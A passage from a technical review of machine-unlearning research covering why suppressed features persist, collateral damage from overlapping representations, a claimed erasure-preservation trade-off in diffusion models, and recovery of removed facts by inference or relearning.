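In the main experiment, the encoder could not change. When Samanta and colleagues let it learn at the same rate as the decoder during silencing, the length of B's contribution to the stored numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501.

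The obvious explanation is that the penalty on B's output drove B out of the encoder. To test this, the researchers took networks they had silenced with the encoder frozen, unfroze the encoder, and trained some of the outputs for another 5,000 steps. They then trained two probes, which are separate classifiers, to detect B from the four stored numbers. One probe was linear, and the other combined many small decision trees and could detect more complicated patterns.

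| Further training | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, without B in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs made B's contribution 80 times smaller, even though no part of the loss measured B's output. This happened only when B was present in the inputs. Training only B's output barely weakened B's contribution, so the penalty was not the main cause.

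The reason is that B disturbs the other outputs. Consider one of them. Let e be its error without B's contribution, and let z be the strength of B minus its average. If v is the size of B's contribution and the decoder multiplies it by c, the error becomes e + cvz. The mean squared error is then

(average of e²) + 2cv · (average of ez) + c²v² · (variance of B).

If B is independent of the features that the network should keep, e and z are unrelated, and the middle term is zero because z averages zero. The last term is the noise that B adds to the other outputs. It grows with v², so gradient descent shrinks v towards zero.

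Samanta and colleagues prove this for any number of outputs and stored numbers. Any part of B's contribution that has no effect on the other outputs doesn't increase the loss, so training leaves it in place. The theorem also assumes that the decoder stays fixed and that B doesn't affect which outputs ReLU cuts off. Real training changes all the weights together, so the theorem explains the pressure on B but does not predict exactly what happens to it.

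Here, forgetting B did not conflict with keeping the other features, whose average error fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Most of that improvement came from unfreezing the encoder, since the error also fell to 0.0162 when B was absent from the training inputs.

The tree probe could still detect B, with an AUROC of 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the stored numbers' typical size reduced this to 0.506, so the remaining signal was faint. It may not strictly be a trace, because a network that had never learned to report B would still receive it as an input, and training that network on the other outputs would also weaken B's contribution, perhaps to a similar level.

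### If B is related to what is kept

The assumption of independence is hard to defend for hazardous knowledge. If B tends to occur with a feature the network should keep, B can help predict that feature, and the middle term in the equation is no longer zero. If the average of ez is −k, the error is lowest when v = k / (c · Var(B)). Training the other outputs then moves B's contribution towards that value and preserves part of it.

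Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* how this can happen with real text. They trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The network gave related words similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". They did not study unlearning, but training such a network to keep "Christmas" would also tend to preserve "December". Dangerous virology is probably related to ordinary virology in a similar way, so continued training on ordinary virology might preserve the dangerous part.

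### Evidence from language models

*Hidden, Not Deleted* shows by example that a feature can be easy to recover even when its output is silent, and that it can survive even when neither a linear probe nor restoring the bias reveals it. The paper does not show how often this happens in language models, where nobody has a complete list of features and knowledge of a subject involves many features across many layers. Samanta and colleagues changed one bias in a very small language model, which raised the average probability of the suppressed token from 0.31% to 0.35%. They do not count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability. Relearning tests give more direct evidence of suppression in large models.

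Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) provide better evidence that shared storage causes collateral damage in language models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, they trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and let biology articles change only that part for some share of the training, which varied between models. The larger that share, the more a model's activations on biology text differed from those on other text.

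They then made all six models forget biology. With both RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost only about a quarter as much performance on other text as the least separated one, for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, the most separated models lost about three-quarters as much, but this difference was within the range of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed the models in other ways, but every model received the same data and unlearning methods.

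Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for overlap between particular people, places and concepts in existing models. They recorded the activations at each name in several standard questions, rescaled them to remove patterns that all names shared, and called two entities superposed if their overlap reached 0.9 in any layer. From 100,000 entities that a user might ask a company to remove, they chose those that overlapped most with a set of targets. They then unlearned the chosen entities without requesting the targets' removal. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

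| Average fall in grade over 12 settings | Unrequested targets | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Requests chosen for overlap | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Random requests of the same size | 0.052 | 0.027 |

In eight of the twelve settings, the targets' grades fell further than those of the entities the developers had meant to remove. One damaged model described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film and a child as a web framework. The paired entities' names had an average spelling overlap of only 0.07, so a person reviewing the requests might not notice the danger. Their meanings were moderately similar, at 0.66, so some pairs were probably related subjects.

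Li and colleagues matched the random requests by size but not by how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities, which may account for part of the difference. Because they searched for the strongest overlaps, the fall of 0.331 measures what a deliberately harmful request can do, and the random requests are a better guide to ordinary use. The damage is what one would expect if the two entities share directions, but high similarity between two activation vectors doesn't prove that a model is short of dimensions.

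They then tried to repair the targets while keeping the requested entities suppressed. Their method trains on the targets, keeps raising the loss on the requested entities and pushes the two groups' activations apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the targets' average grade had fallen from 0.84 to 0.42, and the repair raised it to 0.78. The requested entities' average grade had fallen from 0.81 to 0.40, and it rose to 0.56. In a separate test on one setting, training on the targets alone produced grades of 0.88 for the targets and 0.58 for the requested entities, while the full method produced 0.80 and 0.37.

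## A proved trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping similar ones

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) try to prove that no unlearning method for image generators can erase a concept without damaging similar ones, which experiments on particular methods cannot establish. According to their theorem, if a model represents a concept in much the same way as similar ones, any method that reliably erases it must also change how the model represents the others. The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of the premises are doubtful, and a changed representation does not always mean a lost ability.

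### Overlap, robustness and preservation

The theorem is about diffusion models that generate images from text prompts, such as Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues record the activations at one layer where the model combines the prompt with the unfinished image. They average these activations over the image to get one point in a high-dimensional space for each prompt.

The region of the concept "horse" is the set of points from prompts whose pictures contain a horse. Wang and colleagues widen each region to include every point within a distance r of it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

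κ = (volume of the target's region that lies inside other concepts' regions) / (volume of the target's region).

It is 0 if the target shares nothing and 1 if other concepts cover its whole region.

Erasure is ε-robust if, for every prompt, the edited model draws the target with probability at most ε. This covers indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which may produce a horse without naming one. A model can meet the definition and still contain a trace of the target, because the definition does not cover further training.

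The preservation error γ limits how far, on average, the edit may move activations for prompts about other concepts. If γ is zero, none of those activations change.

Nobody can compute the volume of such a region directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. They measure the share of the target's points that lie close to a point from a similar concept. Two points count as close if they are no further apart than the median distance between pairs of the target's own points. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimates are 0.89 for "dog", 0.82 for "bear", 0.81 for "horse", 0.77 for "cat" and 0.27 for "castle".

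### The bound and its proof

The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

L measures how sensitive the pictures are to the activations. If a prompt's activations move by a distance d, the probability that its picture contains a given concept changes by at most L · d.

The proof starts with a prompt for which the original model is assumed to draw a horse with probability 1. After the edit, this probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By the definition of L, the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.

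A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. The proof assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in this overlap, and that the edit moves those prompts at least as far as it moves the horse prompts. The average movement across all prompts about other concepts is then at least κ times (1 − ε)/L, which is the bound, even if the prompts outside the overlap don't move.

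Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174. With ε at 0.05, erasing "horse" must move horse prompts by at least 5.5 units and prompts about other concepts by at least 4.4 on average. Erasing "castle", which has lower overlap, must move prompts about other concepts by at least 1.5 on average. A developer who wants to erase "horse" but allows prompts about other concepts to move by only 2 on average must accept an ε of at least 0.57.

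With perfect erasure, ε = 0 and the bound becomes γ ≥ κ/L. The right side is positive whenever κ is, so if two concepts overlap, an edit cannot perfectly erase one and perfectly preserve the other. In the bound for linear maps, the damage from an edit also depends on overlap, but this theorem is meant to cover every kind of edit.

### Whether erasure must move the activations

The proof uses L to compare the original and edited models at a single layer, so it assumes that an edit cannot change the picture much without changing the activations at that layer. But an edit to later layers can change the picture and leave those activations as they were. When Samanta and colleagues silenced a feature with the encoder frozen, the stored numbers did not change. A filter that blocks finished pictures of horses would not change any activations either. No finite value of L fits such cases, so the theorem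 gives no positive lower bound for them.

Wang and colleagues reply that L describes the whole network, including paths that bypass the chosen layer. As a separate premise, they limit the theorem to methods that move the target's activations by some minimum distance. This premise adds little for the target's own prompts, because the first step of the proof already uses L to derive a minimum distance.

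They checked both premises. To estimate L, they changed prompts in the original model, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion" or "castle", and compared the change in the activations with the change in the pictures. The ratio was no higher than 0.174 for any of the hundreds of pairs. This differs from the proof, which compares two models on the same prompt. To check the other premise, they erased "horse" with six methods, all of which moved the activations on horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units.

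SEOT, a method that alters the numerical representation of the prompt, is harder to reconcile with the premise. Wang and colleagues measured movement at a later layer and could not detect SEOT's effect there. Yet SEOT removed castles from 98% of the pictures whose prompts asked for one and kept 98% of the model's performance on similar buildings. Castles still appeared in 6.5% of pictures from indirect prompts, down from 9.5% originally.

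*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) also separates erasure methods into those that steer the model away from a concept and those that destroy the model's ability to generate it. A minimum displacement is easier to justify for the second group.

### Whether similar concepts must move too

Most of the conclusion depends on the assumption that activations for prompts about similar concepts move as far as activations for prompts about the target. The definition of L alone implies much less. Suppose a prompt for a donkey made the original model draw a horse with probability q. Robust erasure lowers this probability to at most ε, so the activations must move by at least (q − ε)/L. If the prompt never produced a horse, the activations need not move.

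The proof nevertheless requires the full movement for any donkey prompt whose activations lie close enough to those of horse prompts, and justifies this "by continuity". This assumes that nearby points must move together, which is much of what the theorem is meant to prove. The edited model processes each prompt again from the beginning, so it can treat "horse" and "donkey" differently even if the original model gave them similar activations. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between any of the five targets and its neighbours in one of the text encoders of FLUX, a newer image generator. These encoders convert the prompt into numbers, so the information needed to separate the concepts is available before the model starts generating the image.

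The assumption is reasonable for some neighbours because they are examples of the target. The five neighbours of "dog" are "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever". A model that can never draw a dog cannot draw a labrador, but a developer who wanted to erase dogs would not call that collateral damage. For "horse", the points for "mare" alone cover 78% of the target's points. The points for "donkey" cover 41% and those for "zebra" 30%, so different animals do overlap, though less than the figure of 0.81 suggests.

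The proof also requires a large share of all other prompts to land in the common part, whereas κ measures a share of the target's region. Wang and colleagues use a list of 65 concepts in their main experiments and find seven neighbours for "horse". If only those seven overlap with "horse", at most 7 of the other 64 concepts, or 11%, can have prompts in the common part, while the proof requires 81%. Averaging over only the neighbours would make the assumption more plausible, but would require a separate estimate of how many of their prompts land in the horse region.

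### Whether movement means loss

The theorem measures preservation by how far activations move, but a developer cares whether the model can still draw a donkey. L is only an upper limit on how much the picture can change when activations move a given distance, so activations can move a long way without changing the picture.

In Wang and colleagues' own measurements, the two are only loosely related. Both methods below fine-tune the model, but STEREO also searches for inputs that bring the erased concept back and suppresses those too. "Neighbours kept" is the edited model's accuracy on prompts for similar concepts, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

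| Erased concept | Method | Average movement on neighbour prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | ESD | 128 | 83% |
| Castle | STEREO | 76 | 32% |
| Dog | ESD | 235 | 94% |
| Dog | STEREO | 257 | 2% |

When erasing "castle", ESD moved the activations of neighbouring concepts 1.7 times as far as STEREO did but caused much less damage. When erasing "dog", the two methods moved them by similar distances, but one kept almost all the neighbouring concepts and the other kept almost none.

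Some of the internal movement is also unnecessary. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) took language models that had already forgotten something and trained them to behave more like the original models on unrelated text, while aiming to preserve the forgetting. This generally reduced the movement and left the forgetting largely intact, although the gain in retained ability varied between methods.

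### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each target, they used prompts that named it, indirect prompts built from words that often occur with it in image captions (such as "saddle" for "horse"), prompts for similar concepts, and prompts for unrelated things such as a cactus. A separate model then labelled each picture with the best match from the 65 concepts.

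The table gives averages for six of the methods over the five main targets.

| Method | Target appears from indirect prompts | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEOT | 24.5% | 85% | 99% |
| UCE | 10.5% | 89% | 99% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.0% | 72% | 99% |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 18% | 71% |
| RECE | 3.0% | 56% | 94% |
| SLD | 0.5% | 59% | 89% |

None of the thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90% of the pictures generated from prompts for it while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the parts of the network most associated with the target, came closest, with 94% removed and 76% kept. Every method also damaged neighbours more than unrelated concepts, as the theorem's account of overlap would suggest. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) had already found similar spillover in a benchmark of more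 than 100 concepts.

The results do not show that this much damage is unavoidable. SLD, which steers each picture away from the target as it forms, leaked less than STEREO and kept about three times as many neighbours. UCE, which changes the weights by a formula instead of by training, did better than SEOT on both leakage and neighbours. Much of STEREO's damage must therefore come from the method itself. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also found, in tests on erasing nudity, that STEREO strongly resisted recovery but considerably harmed other content.

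The indirect rates are averages, while ε has to hold for every prompt. A method with an average of 0.5% could still fail badly on a few prompts. The rates also depend on how often the original model drew the target. With "dog", SEOT produced the target from 30% of indirect prompts, slightly more than the unedited model's 27%.

### Whether damage rises with overlap

STEREO kept 32% of neighbours when erasing "castle", 28% for "cat", 15% for "horse", 14% for "bear" and 2% for "dog", which is exactly the order of κ. Four of these five targets are animals with similar values of κ, so Wang and colleagues added "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car", whose κ values range from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The methods erased these targets to different degrees. ESD, for example, removed the tree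 from only 40% of the pictures generated from prompts for one.

Low overlap seems to make a good result easier to achieve. In the results that Wang and colleagues break down by target, only three combinations of method and target passed both the 90% and the 80% marks. Two were for "castle" and one for "snake", the targets with the lowest overlap. A developer can estimate κ before unlearning anything, so Wang and colleagues propose it as an early warning.

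Its value depends on the step and layer at which one measures it. For "castle" it is 0.77 after 10 of the 50 steps that produce a picture, 0.27 after 25 and 0.20 after 40. It also ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The order of the targets is more stable, and Wang and colleagues rely on that.

They also tested the bound by measuring how far activations moved. If a method moves activations no further than the theorem requires, movement should be proportional to κ when erasure is equally strong. STEREO's measurements fit this closely, with implied values of L that differ by only 7.8% between targets. But they measured κ at one layer and movement at another. At the layer where they measured movement, κ is 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat", yet STEREO moved the neighbours of "cat" three times as far as those of "castle". The close fit therefore does not confirm the theorem, which applies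 to a single layer.

Two newer image generators provide limited support. On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets:

| Target on SDXL | κ | Target removed from direct prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 91% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77% |

The damage follows the order of κ even though the method erased "dog" least thoroughly. But with three targets, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

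On FLUX, ESD kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbours of "dog", "cat" and "castle", but at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Damage to similar concepts therefore also occurs on a newer model. We don't know whether this damage rises with κ on FLUX, because the estimate of κ was close to 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot.

### What a bound for language models would need

Wang and colleagues suggest that similar trade-offs may arise in language models, but did not test any. A proof for language models would first need a definition of the skill and a way to recognise it in any answer, because robust erasure has to cover every way of asking. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in models that read both text and pictures, unlearning can block one way of asking and barely affect another. After RMU, one model's accuracy fell from 89% to 2% on multiple-choice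 questions that showed the target in a picture, but only from 86% to 84% when the question named the target instead.

It would also have to account for edits that suppress an answer without changing the activations behind it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that this is possible at a language model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token. If a change in the activations raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. The last step can therefore hide information that the activations still contain. In one of their tests, an unlearned model gave the wrong year for an event, but a decoder trained on its activations four layers from the end recovered the right one.

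A proof of this trade-off would have to show that no available edit can separate the forbidden questions from the ones the model should still answer. Similar activations in the original model are not enough, since unlearning can change the layers that made them similar. The case is stronger if a question about vaccines and a question about weapons require the same intermediate knowledge, but the model might still learn to use that knowledge for one question and refuse the other.

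Finally, the cost should be a loss of correct answers. Chew and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Let d be the required fall in the score on the target knowledge. If the score can change by at most K per unit of change in the weights, the weights must move by at least d/K. Chew and colleagues then assume that any movement of the weights lowers the score on retained knowledge by at least μ/2 times the square of the distance, apart from a possible gain of at most e per unit of distance. The loss of retained knowledge is then at least

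μd²/(2K²) − ed/K,

which is positive if e is smaller than μd/(2K).

The assumption about μ means that moving the weights in any direction harms the retained score. In the linear model, that is true only if the retained inputs span the space of weights. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and present the bound as conditional. A proof would need to settle whether the assumption holds for a large language model.

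Experiments on language models support the link between overlap and damage. *GONE* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, the average probability of the right answer differed by about ten percentage points between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found larger losses on retained examples whose activations were closer to those of the forget set. In the models that Wybitul and colleagues trained, storing biology more separately reduced the damage that two of the three unlearning methods did to knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, related subjects that the methods did nothing to protect. The results for the third method, RMU, were less clear. These experiments measure the damage that particular methods do, but a lower bound has to hold for every method, including untried ones.

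## Knowledge that can be worked out from what is kept

A model can regain a removed fact even if its weights hold no remnant of it. It can infer the fact if other facts it still knows imply it and the model reasons well enough to combine them. A more precise edit to the weights would not prevent this, because the inference relies on knowledge that the developer chose to keep.

### A fact that follows from two others

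Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The fact can come back if three premises hold:

1. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
2. The model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. The model or its user can apply the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child.

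In real families the rule sometimes fails, because the child may come from an earlier marriage, and the conclusion is then only probable.

Blocking the inference means removing at least one premise. If the developer meant to keep all three, that loss is collateral damage by definition. Adding the premise to the forget set would make its loss intended, but the model would lose the same knowledge. A filter that stops the model from stating the conclusion keeps the premises intact, but this is suppression, and a user can still ask for the two facts separately.

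A model can usually deduce a removed fact in more than one way. If Wyatt has a sister and the model knows that her mother is Camila, it can deduce that Camila is also Wyatt's mother without using any fact about Xavier. Wu and colleagues taught models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. Making one fact impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten others.

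The experiments covered four unlearning methods and four models, with 55 target facts unlearned one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other loss. But no method could remove 80% of the facts that had to go to prevent every deduction of the target while keeping 80% of the rest. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% of the rest. The losses were mostly of other family relationships, while biographical facts such as birthplaces survived better.

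A fact that the model can derive from what it kept does not count as a trace when the standard is a model retrained without the removed data, because the retrained model could derive it too. A developer who wants the knowledge to be unavailable would still consider the removal a failure.

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. After a perfect removal of "tiger", the model still knows "big", "striped" and "cat", so a user can describe the animal in a prompt and ask about it. Removing "striped" would prevent this but would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning needs filters on prompts and answers.

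### Scoring the supporting facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much support survives in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, which is not the 2026 paper with the same short title. They chose 200 facts that each model knew from a database built largely on Wikipedia. For each target, they asked the model about related facts, kept those it confirmed with enough confidence, and looked for chains of up to three facts that led to the target. A second language model, with instructions to use only those facts, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported it. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

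(rating before − rating after) / rating before.

Counting the supporting facts lowered measured effectiveness by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half. For gradient ascent on a Llama model, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.622. Some of the larger percentages mean little, such as the 74% drop for training on random labels. That method had hardly worked to begin with, and its score fell only from 0.027 to 0.007.

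In one case, unlearning removed a model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to ownership of the building, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these two links. The inference is plausible but not certain, since a property company may hire many architects. The judge did the reasoning, not the unlearned model, so the score describes what a capable user could reconstruct. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets.

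Wei and colleagues also checked nearby facts that did not support the target. Unlearning that left these intact tended to leave the supporting facts intact too. On Qwen2.5-7B, runs that kept more than 80% of the answers about nearby facts typically preserved between half and nearly all of the supporting facts, while runs that kept less preserved at most 41%. The pattern was weaker on Llama. One run of negative preference optimisation kept 94% of the nearby answers but only 6% of the supporting facts, and scored 0.585. This suggests that a method can sometimes remove supporting facts selectively, although part of the loss may come from facts that only slipped below the confidence threshold.

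### Cutting the routes at the lowest cost

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the supporting facts deliberately. Their method first searches for chains of facts that connect the target's subject to its object. It asks the model about each person or thing it reaches, then adds names that the answers omitted but that were decoded from the model's intermediate activations. A language model then discards chains that do not support the target. Finally, the method weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and computes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain.

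Suppose the fact to be unlearned is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model can deduce it from their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly, so at least one fact about each parent must also be removed. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.7 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.8 that she is Ginny's. If the loss from removing a fact is measured by the model's confidence in it, the best choice is to remove the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father and Molly is Ron's mother, for a total loss of 1.3. Removing all four facts would bring the loss to 3.0. Confidence is a crude measure of loss, since a fact with low confidence may still matter to the model's users.

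Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. Their effectiveness score measures how far confidence falls in the weakest fact of each chain, and a chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong. This score is therefore not comparable with the 2025 score.

| Model and method | What the developer removes | Effectiveness | Answers unchanged on nearby facts | Reasoning score |
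|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, negative preference optimisation with retained text | Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| | Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B, same method | Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
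| Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | Target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

The perfect effectiveness score in the table belongs to a model that changed all its answers on nearby facts and failed every reasoning task, although its MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. Removing the minimum cut avoided that collapse and was more effective than removing the target alone with all five unlearning methods on both models. It usually reduced performance somewhat; with gradient ascent on Qwen, for instance, the share of unchanged answers on nearby facts fell from 0.885 to 0.745. These figures understate the damage because Wang and colleagues excluded the supporting facts from the nearby ones. The score therefore does not count the loss of a premise, which is the one kind of damage that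 is unavoidable according to the argument.

The cut can break only the chains that the search finds. The search took about 80 seconds per target and found at least one valid chain for 93% of targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as a search of the full reference database found. Average effectiveness on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search covered the additional targets less well.

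### Facts that appear in both sets

A model can recover a removed fact most directly when a document it should keep states the same fact. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this case. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents with different styles. Sixty professors appear in every document, and each document has 12 of its own. A model that forgets one document should lose that document's wording and its 12 unique professors but still know the shared sixty, much as a Hopfield network keeps a prototype after losing one of the copies that formed it.

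| Model | Score on facts found only in the removed document | Score on shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |

The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct wording. Retraining removed the facts found only in the documents to be forgotten and kept the shared ones, so the two aims are compatible here. All nine unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tested did worse than retraining on both aims. Some of the damage is due to the stopping rule, because each run continued until the score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. But most methods harmed the shared facts even more than the facts found only in the retained documents.

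### Links that predict which prompts leak

Facts can be connected without implying one another. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, mapped which names occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They gave each prompt an entanglement score by adding up, over the names in it,

(number of mentions) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central name).

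Prompts that name central figures, or many people close to them, therefore score highly.

Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores drew more correct answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then unlearned each subject with two methods. "Who's Harry Potter", which trains a model to give generic replies in place of specific ones, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained text, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers think this happened because well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

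To test for a causal effect, they rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more people or things. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after unlearning with "Who's Harry Potter" but fell from 13% to 4% after unlearning with gradient ascent. An extra name may also give the model a clue, so the test does not isolate the effect of links inside the model. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for prompts that appealed to authority. These had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent they drew more correct answers than direct questions did in all eight combinations of subject and model.

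The scores are still useful for deciding what to test. Combined with the method, model size, subject and prompt style, they predicted which held-out prompts would get correct answers (AUROC 0.834).

### Stored, derivable or rediscoverable

A correct answer after unlearning can have three sources, which call for different remedies.

| The removed fact is | What the model still has | Would a retrained model have it? | What would prevent recovery |
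|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | The fact itself, perhaps suppressed | No | A more thorough removal |
| Derivable | Other facts that imply it | Yes, if the retained text teaches them | Removing a premise |
| Rediscoverable | A general skill that could find it with new evidence or experiments | Yes | Removing the skill, or limiting access to tools and evidence |

One way to look for a stored fact is to ask a question that needs it as an intermediate step. To test whether a model has forgotten a man's country of citizenship, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, ask on which continent he held citizenship. After negative preference optimisation, Llama-3.1-8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After RMU, the loss was larger on some other forms of question than on direct ones,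 at 82% for questions that used an alias and 22% for direct questions. Direct questions can therefore overstate or understate how much a model has forgotten.

To test whether a model can rediscover a fact, an evaluator has to remove the fact's premises as well. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a mathematical result together with its paraphrases, the smaller results it rests on and any chain of facts that leads to it. If the model then proves the result from permitted axioms and a proof checker accepts the proof, the model has rediscovered it.

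Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a looser version of this test. They trained three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to stop disclosing one of 20 classic algorithms, then gave them programming problems that required it. The models could run code and received feedback on failed attempts. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the algorithms without hints, and none recovered any of the other nine in 128 attempts each. The failures included Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, and most of the successes were simple algorithms.

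Some of these successes may come from stored knowledge that the unlearning missed, so Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on how often these models reinvent what was removed. A hint describing the steps raised the largest model's average success rate from 35% to 73%, so it had kept much of the skill needed to turn an idea into a working program.

### When the derivation is long or unreliable

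A modest improvement in reasoning can let a model recover removed knowledge through a derivation that was previously too long for it to follow. If each step of a ten-step derivation succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole derivation succeeds only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Repeated attempts help if the user can recognise a correct answer. A method that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts, and if the task is to write a program, a test suite can pick out the one that runs correctly. No similar test identifies the name of Camila's child, since a wrong name looks as plausible as the right one. The reply is strongest for arbitrary facts, such as a telephone number, which can't be worked out from general knowledge.

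Models can also combine scattered evidence without writing out any steps. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and one called only "City 50337". The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable across the study's tasks, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

A model that writes out its reasoning may reveal information there that unlearning was meant to remove. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that after RMU, a model's final answers to WMDP questions were less accurate, but sensitive material still appeared in its reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines the goal for such models as preventing the forgotten information from being revealed or reconstructed in either the reasoning or the answer.

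A user can ask the unlearned model for the premises and give them to a stronger model to do the reasoning, much as Wei and colleagues gave them to a judge. A derivation that is too hard when a developer releases a model may therefore become easy later, even if the released weights never change. If the premises are common knowledge, though, the stronger model already has them, and removing them from the first model would damage it without preventing the derivation.

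## Why relearning part of a forgotten set brings back the rest

A network can also recover a removed fact that it couldn't infer from anything else it knows. Retraining it on some forgotten items often improves its performance on the others, even when the items are unrelated. The items share weights, so a change that restores one can undo part of the damage to another. How much returns depends on the direction in which forgetting moved the weights. Random damage allows some recovery, but if forgetting shrank the weights, retraining on some items makes the others worse. Deliberate unlearning can allow more recovery than random damage does, or none.

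### Savings

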